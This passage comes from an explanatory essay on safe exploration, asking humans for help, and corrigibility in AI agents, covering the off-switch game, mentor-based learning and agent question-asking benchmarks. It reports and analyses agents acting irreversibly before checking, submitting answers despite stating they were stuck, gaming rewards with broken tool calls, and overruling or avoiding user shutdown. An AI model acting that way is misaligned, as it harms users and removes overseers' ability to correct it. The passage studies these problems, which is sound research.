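Microsoft's film-watchers had agreed to take part in a study, whereas users of a deployed product usually enter a trial by random assignment. For Copilot, Microsoft draws a small fraction of eligible users of the standard version of its VS Code editor and splits them between the current system and a candidate for five to 14 days. It stopped the trials of four candidates early, mostly because interim results showed clear harm. A programmer who lets Cursor choose the model may use one version of Composer in the morning and another in the afternoon. Cursor has described this on its website, but programmers can't tell from the post which version produced a particular edit.

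The stakes vary. A bad inline suggestion wastes a few seconds. Google hid videos from people for a month to see whether their satisfaction would suffer, and it did. Video-makers were also subjects of that experiment, since the group their videos were assigned to determined who could see them. Han and colleagues released their Love-trained models to users after offline scores had shown that the models were less helpful and less safe than the baseline. Some of those users came to the chatbot for companionship or help with a relationship.

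Telling people that they are in an experiment may affect their feedback, which is a scientific reason not to tell them. During an internal Copilot trial, Microsoft surveyed about 200 of the most active users in the group with the new model. Of the 25 who replied, 22 had noticed no difference in quality and three thought it had improved. All of them knew they were in an experiment, and Microsoft warns that this may have affected their answers. But a vendor can tell users that it runs trials, and let them decline, without revealing which version they have.

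Consent to a trial is also separate from consent to the use of data. GitHub's opt-out covers training on a person's interactions, but someone who opts out could still receive a candidate model trained on other users' interactions. Refusing either one would change the feedback the vendor collects. If the programmers who opt out tend to work on sensitive code, the vendor will have less evidence about how its model performs on the work where mistakes do the most harm.

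## Irreversible mistakes and asking a person first

A cap on average loss allows a bad trial as long as the gains from many good ones offset it, so it doesn't prevent a single trial from deleting a production database. The main alternative is for the system to ask a person before it tries an action whose outcome it can't predict.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can't safely try either action, but if it avoids one, it may miss the high reward.

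Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the difficulty precise with two possible environments. In the first, action *a* earns one point per round, and taking action *b* even once prevents the agent from earning anything from then on. The second environment swaps the two actions. If the agent chooses *a* first with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is about (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. One of these is at least T/2, so no algorithm can do well in both. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling don't help, because the agent's first action can trap it before it has any feedback to learn from.

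Ordinary regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. In a bandit, the same arms are available in every round, whatever the algorithm did before. In reinforcement learning, many results assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each episode, or that it can get from any state to any other. Others measure regret from the agent's current state, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad incurs no further regret.

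Kosoy points out that algorithms with a phase of random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. An epsilon-greedy agent that chooses between two commands and explores 10% of the time will pick the worse one 5% of the time. If that command wipes a database, the database has about a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 choices.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that the danger remains even for an agent with a much more modest goal than low regret. Their theorem concerns *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents. In every environment a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward approaches, with probability 1, the best attainable from its current position. This standard is lenient because an agent caught in a trap can still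 meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

The theorem needs one assumption about the agent's actual environment, called "No Heaven", which is that no course of action brings the agent permanently close to maximal reward. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε.

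If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either it happens or the agent eventually stops having any recognisable opportunity to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities "incapacitated", because an agent with wide powers in the real world could lose all access to danger only by losing most of those powers. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital that takes away pens. The word would not suit a chess program, which is no less capable for being unable to destroy itself.

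The proof works by showing that the agent must try everything again and again:

1. Suppose that, in some recurring situation, the agent follows a certain course of action only a finite number of times, say four.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one exactly until the fifth attempt and then gives maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment too.
3. The agent never makes the fifth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments and it behaves the same way in both.
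4. In the second environment it keeps passing up maximal reward. It is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts the premise.

So the agent follows every course of action infinitely often, including the ones that might destroy it. If each of those attempts has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 of them is below 0.7%, and that chance shrinks towards zero as the attempts continue.

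Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that are optimal only on average over time, which include a version of Thompson sampling. The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some environments from the start or that gives up on unlikely ones. In one of their examples, a Bayesian agent can take a safe action worth half a point per step or try another that may start to earn a full point at some unknown time. At the start, one trial is worthwhile. But if a trial at step 100 earns nothing, the agent is about 99% sure that the second action will never earn anything, and it does better to stop trying. It may miss something good, so it is not asymptotically optimal, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff in a dangerous environment.

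### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a *mentor*, a person whom it can query and who shows what they would do. The agent, Mentee, starts with a range of hypotheses about how its environment works and how the mentor behaves, and updates their probabilities as it goes. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward on its current beliefs. Otherwise it hands the step to the mentor, with probability

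$$\beta = \sum_{m \ge 1} w_m \sum_{k} \min\left(\frac{\eta\,V_{m,k}}{m},\; 1\right), \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Here k runs from 0 to m − 1, stopping earlier if it reaches the first step, and $V_{m,k}$ is how much Mentee expected, k steps ago, to learn from m steps of the mentor's actions. Mentee measures learning by the KL divergence between its beliefs after those steps and before them. The constant η sets how readily it defers. The weights $w_m$, each counted once for every k, add up to at most one, so β is a valid probability. The formula includes estimates from earlier steps so that Mentee doesn't take back control just after the mentor has begun a long manoeuvre that Mentee could learn from.

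This rule guarantees that the probability of deferral goes to zero and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The first guarantee holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, the information it gained would eventually exceed the total available. The second holds because, once the mentor has nothing more to teach it, Mentee can predict the reward from following the mentor, and it would switch to the mentor's behaviour if its own brought less.

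Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, to whom it deferred on about 6.7% of steps.

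The guarantees do not make Mentee safe overall. It never explores on its own, but it may enter a trap while exploiting if its beliefs generalise badly to a situation the mentor never showed it.

### When asking less often is fatal

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examined how much help an agent needs. In their model, the payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in situation x at step t. The agent survives only if it avoids catastrophe at every step, so they multiply the payoffs instead of adding them up:

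$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The first product is the chance that the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ would survive all T steps, and the second is the chance that the agent would. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice we can see whether a disaster occurred but not how likely it was. It can learn only by asking the mentor.

An answer is useful only if it carries over to other situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*: for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

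$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

If the mentor took an action in one situation, taking the same action in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do there.

Even with this assumption, they prove that if an agent queries the mentor on a share of steps that shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their construction places situations at random on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the next.

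With L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query. The agent therefore guesses on about 90% of steps and gets half of those wrong, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave a survival probability of $e^{-11.25}$, about 1 in 77,000. By the ordinary measure, which adds up losses, this agent would look very good, losing about 11 points out of a million.

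### Acting in familiar situations and asking in unfamiliar ones

Plaut and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy is limited in complexity, meaning that it belongs to a known class that is learnable in the standard sense. The construction above has no such limit, because the safe action can change arbitrarily from section to section and the number of sections grows with T. One version of the condition requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of actions. It also requires that situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region.

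The algorithm keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the class. In outline, it does the following at each step:

1. It draws a candidate policy according to the weights and notes the action that this policy proposes.
2. It looks through the situations in which it previously asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action.
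3. If even the nearest one is further away than a threshold, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. At random times, it also asks the mentor in order to reduce the weights of candidates that disagree with the answer.

Under step 2, even in a familiar situation, the agent asks before doing something that the mentor did not do in any similar situation.

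The fifth step limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would have done. The distance test limits the damage from each departure, because the mentor took the same action somewhere nearby. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of steps with a query approach zero as T grows.

### High reward without resets

A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent that does nothing may avoid it too. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to ordinary reward in an environment with irreversible changes and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that goes to Hell when its mentor would have gone to Heaven therefore falls almost T points short.

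The algorithm stays the same, and the new work is in the proof, which splits the regret into two parts. One part is the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would have in the situations the agent reached. The other is the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have. To bound the second part, the proof treats any undesirable change of state as a "catastrophe" in the earlier sense. The agent avoids these changes nearly as well as the mentor does, so it visits nearly the same situations. Each such change can reduce later reward by up to T points, so the total regret is at most about T times the regret for avoiding catastrophe.

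With situations described by n numbers, the query total and the regret both grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

In one dimension over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent departs from the mentor's choice about 32 times. Each departure adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so the total is at most about 3%. The loss of reward is about 3% of the maximum, and the agent asks the mentor on about 3% of steps.

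The exponent is below 1 for every n, so the share of steps with a query always goes to zero eventually. That share shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, however, which is very slow when n is large:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a query, over a million steps | Increase in T needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16-fold |
| 2 | 10% | 64-fold |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2-million-fold |
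| 512 | 99% | about $10^{309}$-fold |

The last row uses the length of the summaries that DEPO takes from a language model's internal activity. Under this bound, an agent that judged familiarity by such summaries would never become self-sufficient in practice. Far fewer queries might be enough if real situations cluster in a small part of the space, as they may, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has exactly the same exponent even though it assumes that every error is recoverable, so the weakness doesn't come from irreversibility. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of examples so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

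### What the guarantee needs from the world

The algorithm has to measure how similar two situations are in the ways that matter for safety. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. These normally carry about the same risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat them as far apart. Such jumps are common in software. A command that clears a test database may differ from one that clears the live database by a single word in a configuration file, and a measure based on similar text would classify the second situation as familiar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on perfect distances, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and that this is still a major open problem.

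The mentor also has to be safe, because the theorems guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

In these models, the agent hands the decision to a mentor, who then acts, whereas most deployed agents propose an action and ask a person to approve it. Cohen and colleagues explain that a competent person may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is complex and unfamiliar, yet might not recognise the danger when shown it. Such a person would be safe as a mentor but not as an approver. If the person can reliably recognise danger, letting them veto actions is better because it interrupts the agent less.

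Finally, the answer has to arrive before the agent acts. A coding agent can wait overnight for a reply if its user accepts the delay, but a car that meets something unfamiliar at motorway speed cannot, and waiting may itself be an irreversible mistake. In the models, the agent also decides when it is familiar enough with a situation to stop asking, without needing a person's permission.

### Surpassing the mentor

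Plaut and colleagues measure success against the mentor, so an agent that perfectly copies a mediocre mentor has no regret. Kosoy's earlier result is stronger in this respect because the agent approaches the best possible reward even if its advisor rarely acts optimally, as long as the advisor is "sane". A sane advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, takes a long-term optimal action with more than some minimum probability.

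Always delegating to such an advisor would not be enough. In a ten-armed bandit, for example, every choice is recoverable, so an advisor who picks at random counts as sane but keeps losing reward.

Kosoy's agent instead treats the advisor's behaviour as evidence about safety and works out for itself what is best. It has a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. If any remaining hypothesis rules the action out, the agent delegates to the advisor, whose choice helps narrow the list. The agent also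 drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, with a small risk of dropping the true one.

An agent with a longer planning horizon needs to delegate a smaller share of its steps. When the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on the number of delegations only doubles, and the bound on average regret per step halves. These rates are much better than those of Plaut and colleagues for situations with many dimensions, but the bounds grow roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses. The rates also depend on a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, whereas a coding agent will hardly ever see the same files and instructions twice, and nobody can list every way its environment might work.

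### Asking when the model is uncertain

Practical systems usually replace these tests with a measure of the model's uncertainty. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, use the entropy of the policy's choice:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action. With two actions, it is 0.20 when the policy picks one 95% of the time and 0.69 when it picks both equally often. The algorithm asks an expert whenever the entropy exceeds a threshold λ. The expert either recommends an action, which the algorithm takes, or penalizes the algorithm when its own choice differs from the recommendation.

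The team tested this on three public datasets in which the algorithm had to choose a correct label for each item. The simulated experts gave correct advice between 20% and 80% of the time. The method beat the two comparison methods while consulting the expert on fewer than 30% of training steps.

More accurate experts did not always help. On the Delicious dataset, one learning algorithm's mean cumulative regret rose from 101 with penalties from a 20%-accurate expert to 140 with penalties from an 80%-accurate one. With recommended actions, it rose from 111 to 137. Seraj and colleagues suggest that accurate advice led the algorithm to exploit too early, while bad advice made it try a wider range of actions. Bad advice could help only because a wrong label loses only one point. If some labels had been traps, the 20%-accurate expert would have been the most dangerous. The team also chose the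 best threshold for each dataset by trying several, which an agent facing irreversible actions can't do.

Entropy has a more basic flaw as a signal for asking. A policy that splits evenly between two equally good actions has high entropy and no need of help, while one that is confidently wrong has low entropy. Google DeepMind's method for choosing comparisons avoids the first error by looking for disagreement among many predictions, but all of them may be confidently wrong together. *Uncertainty* also leaves out what is at stake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the better rule, which is to defer when

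$$\text{model's expected loss} > \text{expert's expected loss} + \text{cost of asking}$$

Suppose a wrong deletion would lose 10,000 minutes of work, the agent has a 1% chance of being wrong, the user has a 0.1% chance, and a question takes five minutes. The expected loss is 100 minutes without asking and 15 with it, so the agent should ask. If the agent is 40% likely to pick a variable name that the user would spend a minute changing, the expected loss is only 0.4 minutes, so it should go ahead without asking. An entropy threshold would make the agent ask about the variable name but not the deletion. Comparing expected losses still requires a believable estimate of the agent's chance of being wrong, and in a Heaven or Hell situation the agent has no basis for one.

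*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains that deferring to a person can help most before the agent commits to an action, and less as side effects accumulate. Waiting may provide evidence about whether the agent needs help, but it also gives the agent more time to do something irreversible.

### Do language-model agents ask at the right moments?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, which means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, with 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models' skill at the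 tasks was largely unrelated to their skill at holding back.

Some agents noticed the problem only after they had done the damage. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then reported that the rebooking had failed. Judged by its final message alone, such an agent would seem to have stopped sensibly, so Liu and colleagues also checked whether it had already used a tool that changes something. In this example the agent could have avoided the mistake without a mentor by first looking up the available seats, which is reversible.

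Coding agents have similar difficulty asking questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could question a simulated person, who supplied a missing piece only when asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed in at least one of three attempts and the share of missing pieces it asked about.

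| Model | Database: told everything | Database: had to ask | Gaps asked about | Programming: told everything | Programming: had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

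The drop in completed tasks exaggerates the weakness, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would still fail 59% of the time on a single attempt. The share of gaps that agents asked about is a fairer measure, and it was low for every model on programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that on these tasks agents fall back on common engineering practice and don't notice that they are guessing. The models date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

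The GPT models mostly proceeded on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm cannot fail in this way because it always asks a person when a situation fails the familiarity test.

Agents can't ask all their questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the database instructions but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Claude had to begin the work to find out what it didn't know, so an agent needs to be able to explore reversibly before it takes actions it can't undo.

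Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. Leaving aside the final reward, asking a question increases the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap, the same threshold as in Cursor's example for Tab. The penalty discourages needless questions, a limit that was missing when Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks and vice versa. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a wrong guess would mean rerunning a query or losing the data.

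## When a system should accept human correction

A user may refuse an agent's request for permission, or stop an agent that hasn't asked for it. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. An agent that plans ahead has a reason not to be corrigible, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee after it has been switched off.

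### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent would want to keep its off switch working. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot's goal is to maximise that value, but it is uncertain what U is. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U.
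- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The outcome is worth U if the person lets it go ahead and 0 if the person switches it off.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never less than the robot would get from acting or from switching itself off. Averaging over everything the robot thinks U might be gives

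$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The person's decision gives the robot information about the sign of U, and information that takes nothing to obtain can't hurt a rational decision-maker.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Deferring to a rational person is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the person blocks the action when it would be worth −20.

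The argument fails if the person's decision is unrelated to U. If lightning shut the robot down at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of the action's average value, and the robot would always do at least as well by acting or switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the person as someone who chooses for a reason, rather than as part of the robot's surroundings.

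### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones. If the person in the example makes each kind of mistake at rate e, deferring is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) \;-\; 0.2 \times 20 \times e \;=\; 8 - 12e$$

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. More generally, if a good outcome with probability p gains G and a bad one loses L, and acting looks better than stopping, deferring wins when

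$$e \;<\; \frac{(1-p)L}{pG + (1-p)L}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving.

Adults make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so a single error rate understates their reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows an action of value U with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person allows the +10 action 88% of the time and the −20 action 2% of the time, and deferring is worth about 7.0. With β = 20, the person allows them 62% and 27% of the time, and deferring is worth 3.9, slightly less than acting.

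If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having the person's decision track U, and it disappears as the robot's uncertainty σ² goes to zero. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic. It proves that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

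### How learning erodes the reason to defer

Now suppose feedback raises the robot's confidence that the action is good from 0.8 to 0.99. Acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring wins only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. The robot now has less to gain from the person's judgement, even though the person is as reliable as before.

Very little feedback can have this effect. Suppose a user is wrong 10% of the time and an agent starts with a 0.8 probability that its action is good, or odds of 4 to 1. If the user approves the action, the odds rise to 36 to 1, and the error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile falls from 33% to 5%. The user's error rate is now above that threshold, so the agent does better to act without asking when the same decision comes up again. A refusal would only bring the odds back to 4 to 1, at which acting still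 beats stopping, so a second, equally reliable opinion could not change what the agent should do. This is sensible if the agent's model is accurate, but it means that everyday approvals can weaken a deployed system's reason to keep asking.

A developer could try to prevent this by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of its customer's preferences. Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait. But past a point, the exaggeration reduced the value the robot produced, because the robot became worse at choosing an action to propose. Value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from exaggeration was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for general-purpose assistants.

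### Obedience and wrong models

*Should Robots Be Obedient?*, by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), examined the same tension over a series of orders. If a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences and acts on them can do better than one that follows every order literally. It can use past orders to recognise a mistaken one. But this advantage depends on a good model of what the person cares about and how often they make mistakes. Milli and colleagues studied how performance degrades when that model is wrong, and concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience.

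Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes the stronger objection that a mistake in the model can remove the incentive to accept shutdown altogether. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In these models, a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it must infer. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that deleting some old files is good, with the same stakes as before, and assumes that its user errs 10% of the time. After one refusal, its odds fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1. Acting is worthwhile at any odds above 2 to 1, so the agent would overrule the user. After a second, independent refusal, the odds would fall to about 1.2 to 1 and the agent would stop.

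But suppose the user is refusing because the law requires the company to keep the files, and the agent's model doesn't account for such reasons. If the model gives zero probability to the deletion being harmful, the agent will attribute every refusal to user error, however many there are. The agent is confident because its model leaves out the real reason, and this is the kind of case where the off switch is most needed.

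Developers could give the agent a wider range of hypotheses, including that its own model is wrong. This helps if they can anticipate roughly what they might have left out. Carey instead argues for systems that would obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component is correct, so that safety doesn't depend on the whole model being right.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

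The original game also assumes that the person can judge the action correctly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and shows that private information can lead an agent to avoid shutdown even when it shares the person's goals.

Suppose the agent wants to delete some files and has checked whether they have a backup, but the user can't see what it found. The deletion is worth +10 with a backup and −20 without one. The user thinks a backup exists with probability 0.6, so they expect the deletion to be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and a rational user will refuse. If the agent always defers, the payoff is therefore always 0. If it deletes without asking when it has found a backup, and otherwise leaves the files alone, the average payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The user would prefer that policy too if they could trust the agent to follow it.

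Showing the user the backup would solve this case. Showing evidence would not help if it were too long or technical for the user to check, which becomes more likely as systems become more capable than their supervisors. The user also cannot tell an agent with good private evidence from one that has misread the backup log, since both delete the files without asking.

### Deference that does not rest on uncertainty

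Some proposals try to make an agent corrigible no matter how confident it is. In 2015, Soares and colleagues studied how to adjust an agent's goals so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach can at best make the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown or to keep the switch working.

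A newer proposal (Aran Nayebi, 2025) uses *lexicographic* goals, which an agent ranks instead of trading off against one another. A lower goal matters only when the options are equal on every higher one. Overman and Bayati (2025) report in *The Oversight Game* that this framework provably meets standard criteria for corrigibility without requiring uncertainty about preferences. If deference ranks above usefulness, raising the agent's confidence from 0.8 to 0.99 doesn't change whether it defers.

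The drawback of always deferring is that the agent also obeys mistaken corrections. At 0.99 confidence and a 10% human error rate, deferring is worth 8.89 and acting is worth 9.7, so always deferring loses 0.81 per decision. But if the true probability is still 0.8, deferring gains 2.8. Always deferring is therefore the better rule if the agent is overconfident in this way more than about 22% of the time. That threshold falls as the possible harm grows, so the case for always deferring is stronger for dangerous actions.

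### Learning when people interrupt

Even an agent that never plans to avoid its off switch can learn to avoid it through training. Suppose an agent can either migrate a database, which earns a reward of 10 if it finishes, or write documentation, which earns 6. Its user stops half the migrations because the server is busy, and a stopped migration earns nothing. Migrations then average 5, so the agent learns to write documentation, even though the user wanted the migrations and objected only to their timing.

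*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how to avoid this bias. It treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, rather than as a fact about the task. The learning rule must then evaluate the agent's own choices without counting the forced ones against them. Two standard algorithms show the difference. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and move the estimate towards a target:

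$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}}) \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the weight on later rewards. Sarsa uses the next action that occurred, even if it was a forced stop, so with γ = 1 its estimate for starting a migration settles around 5. Q-learning uses the best action available next, which is to finish, so its estimate approaches 10 and the agent keeps choosing migrations. Q-learning also gives the agent no reason to seek interruptions. If stopping earned more reward than finishing, the agent would learn to stop by itself instead of provoking the user to intervene.

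Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this works for *off-policy* methods, which can learn about one policy while following another, and that it requires limits on how often interruptions occur. If the user stopped every migration, the agent would never learn the reward for finishing one. They call the result complementary to theirs because it ensures that interruptions don't distort learning, whereas the off-switch game is about whether the best policy allows interruptions.

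In the off-switch game, the agent treats an interruption as evidence about what the person wants, whereas safe interruptibility requires the agent to learn nothing from it. Learning nothing is right if the user stops a migration because the server is busy, but wrong if they stop it because it is deleting customer records. A log may record both interruptions in the same way.

The problem is harder for assistants such as Composer, which learn from data produced by their current policy. If the vendor counts a stopped session as a failure, the model may learn to avoid whatever makes users press stop, including clear explanations of a risky step. If the vendor discards stopped sessions, the model may learn to get stopped when a task is going badly, much as Composer learned to issue broken tool calls.

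### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game involves a single decision and a person who is always watching. Overman and Bayati extend it to a sequence of decisions and a person with limited attention. They leave a trained agent's policy unchanged and add a layer around it. At each step, the policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and the person simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead.

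In the main version both players receive the same reward. They lose a large amount for an unsafe action and a small amount each time the agent asks or the person oversees. In the paper's first experiment, the penalty is 50 and each small cost is 0.1. When the proposed action is unsafe, the immediate payoffs are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
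| **Agent asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

When the agent plays and the person oversees, the effort of overseeing lowers the person's payoff, but they still can't stop the action. Overman and Bayati deliberately exclude an override to represent settings where forced intervention is infeasible or too expensive, and to isolate the agent's incentive to ask. Safety in the model therefore depends on whether the agent asks. If the person could override the agent at any time, they could prevent the harm without being asked, and the top right payoff would be −0.1.

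#### The two theorems

The first theorem says that if the agent benefits from switching from asking to playing in some state, the switch can't make the person worse off. It requires the game to be a *Markov potential game*, in which each player's value is the sum of a shared function Φ and a remainder that the player's own policy can't affect:

$$V_{\text{AI}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + D_{\text{AI}}(\pi_{\text{H}}), \qquad V_{\text{H}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + D_{\text{H}}(\pi_{\text{AI}})$$

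When only the agent changes its policy, its remainder stays the same, so any gain it makes is a gain in Φ. The person receives the same gain plus any change in $D_{\text{H}}$. The theorem's other condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that $D_{\text{H}}$ does not fall when the agent asks less. This rules out a person who values being asked for its own sake. If both players share one reward, both conditions hold and the theorem is almost trivial, since whatever benefits one benefits the other.

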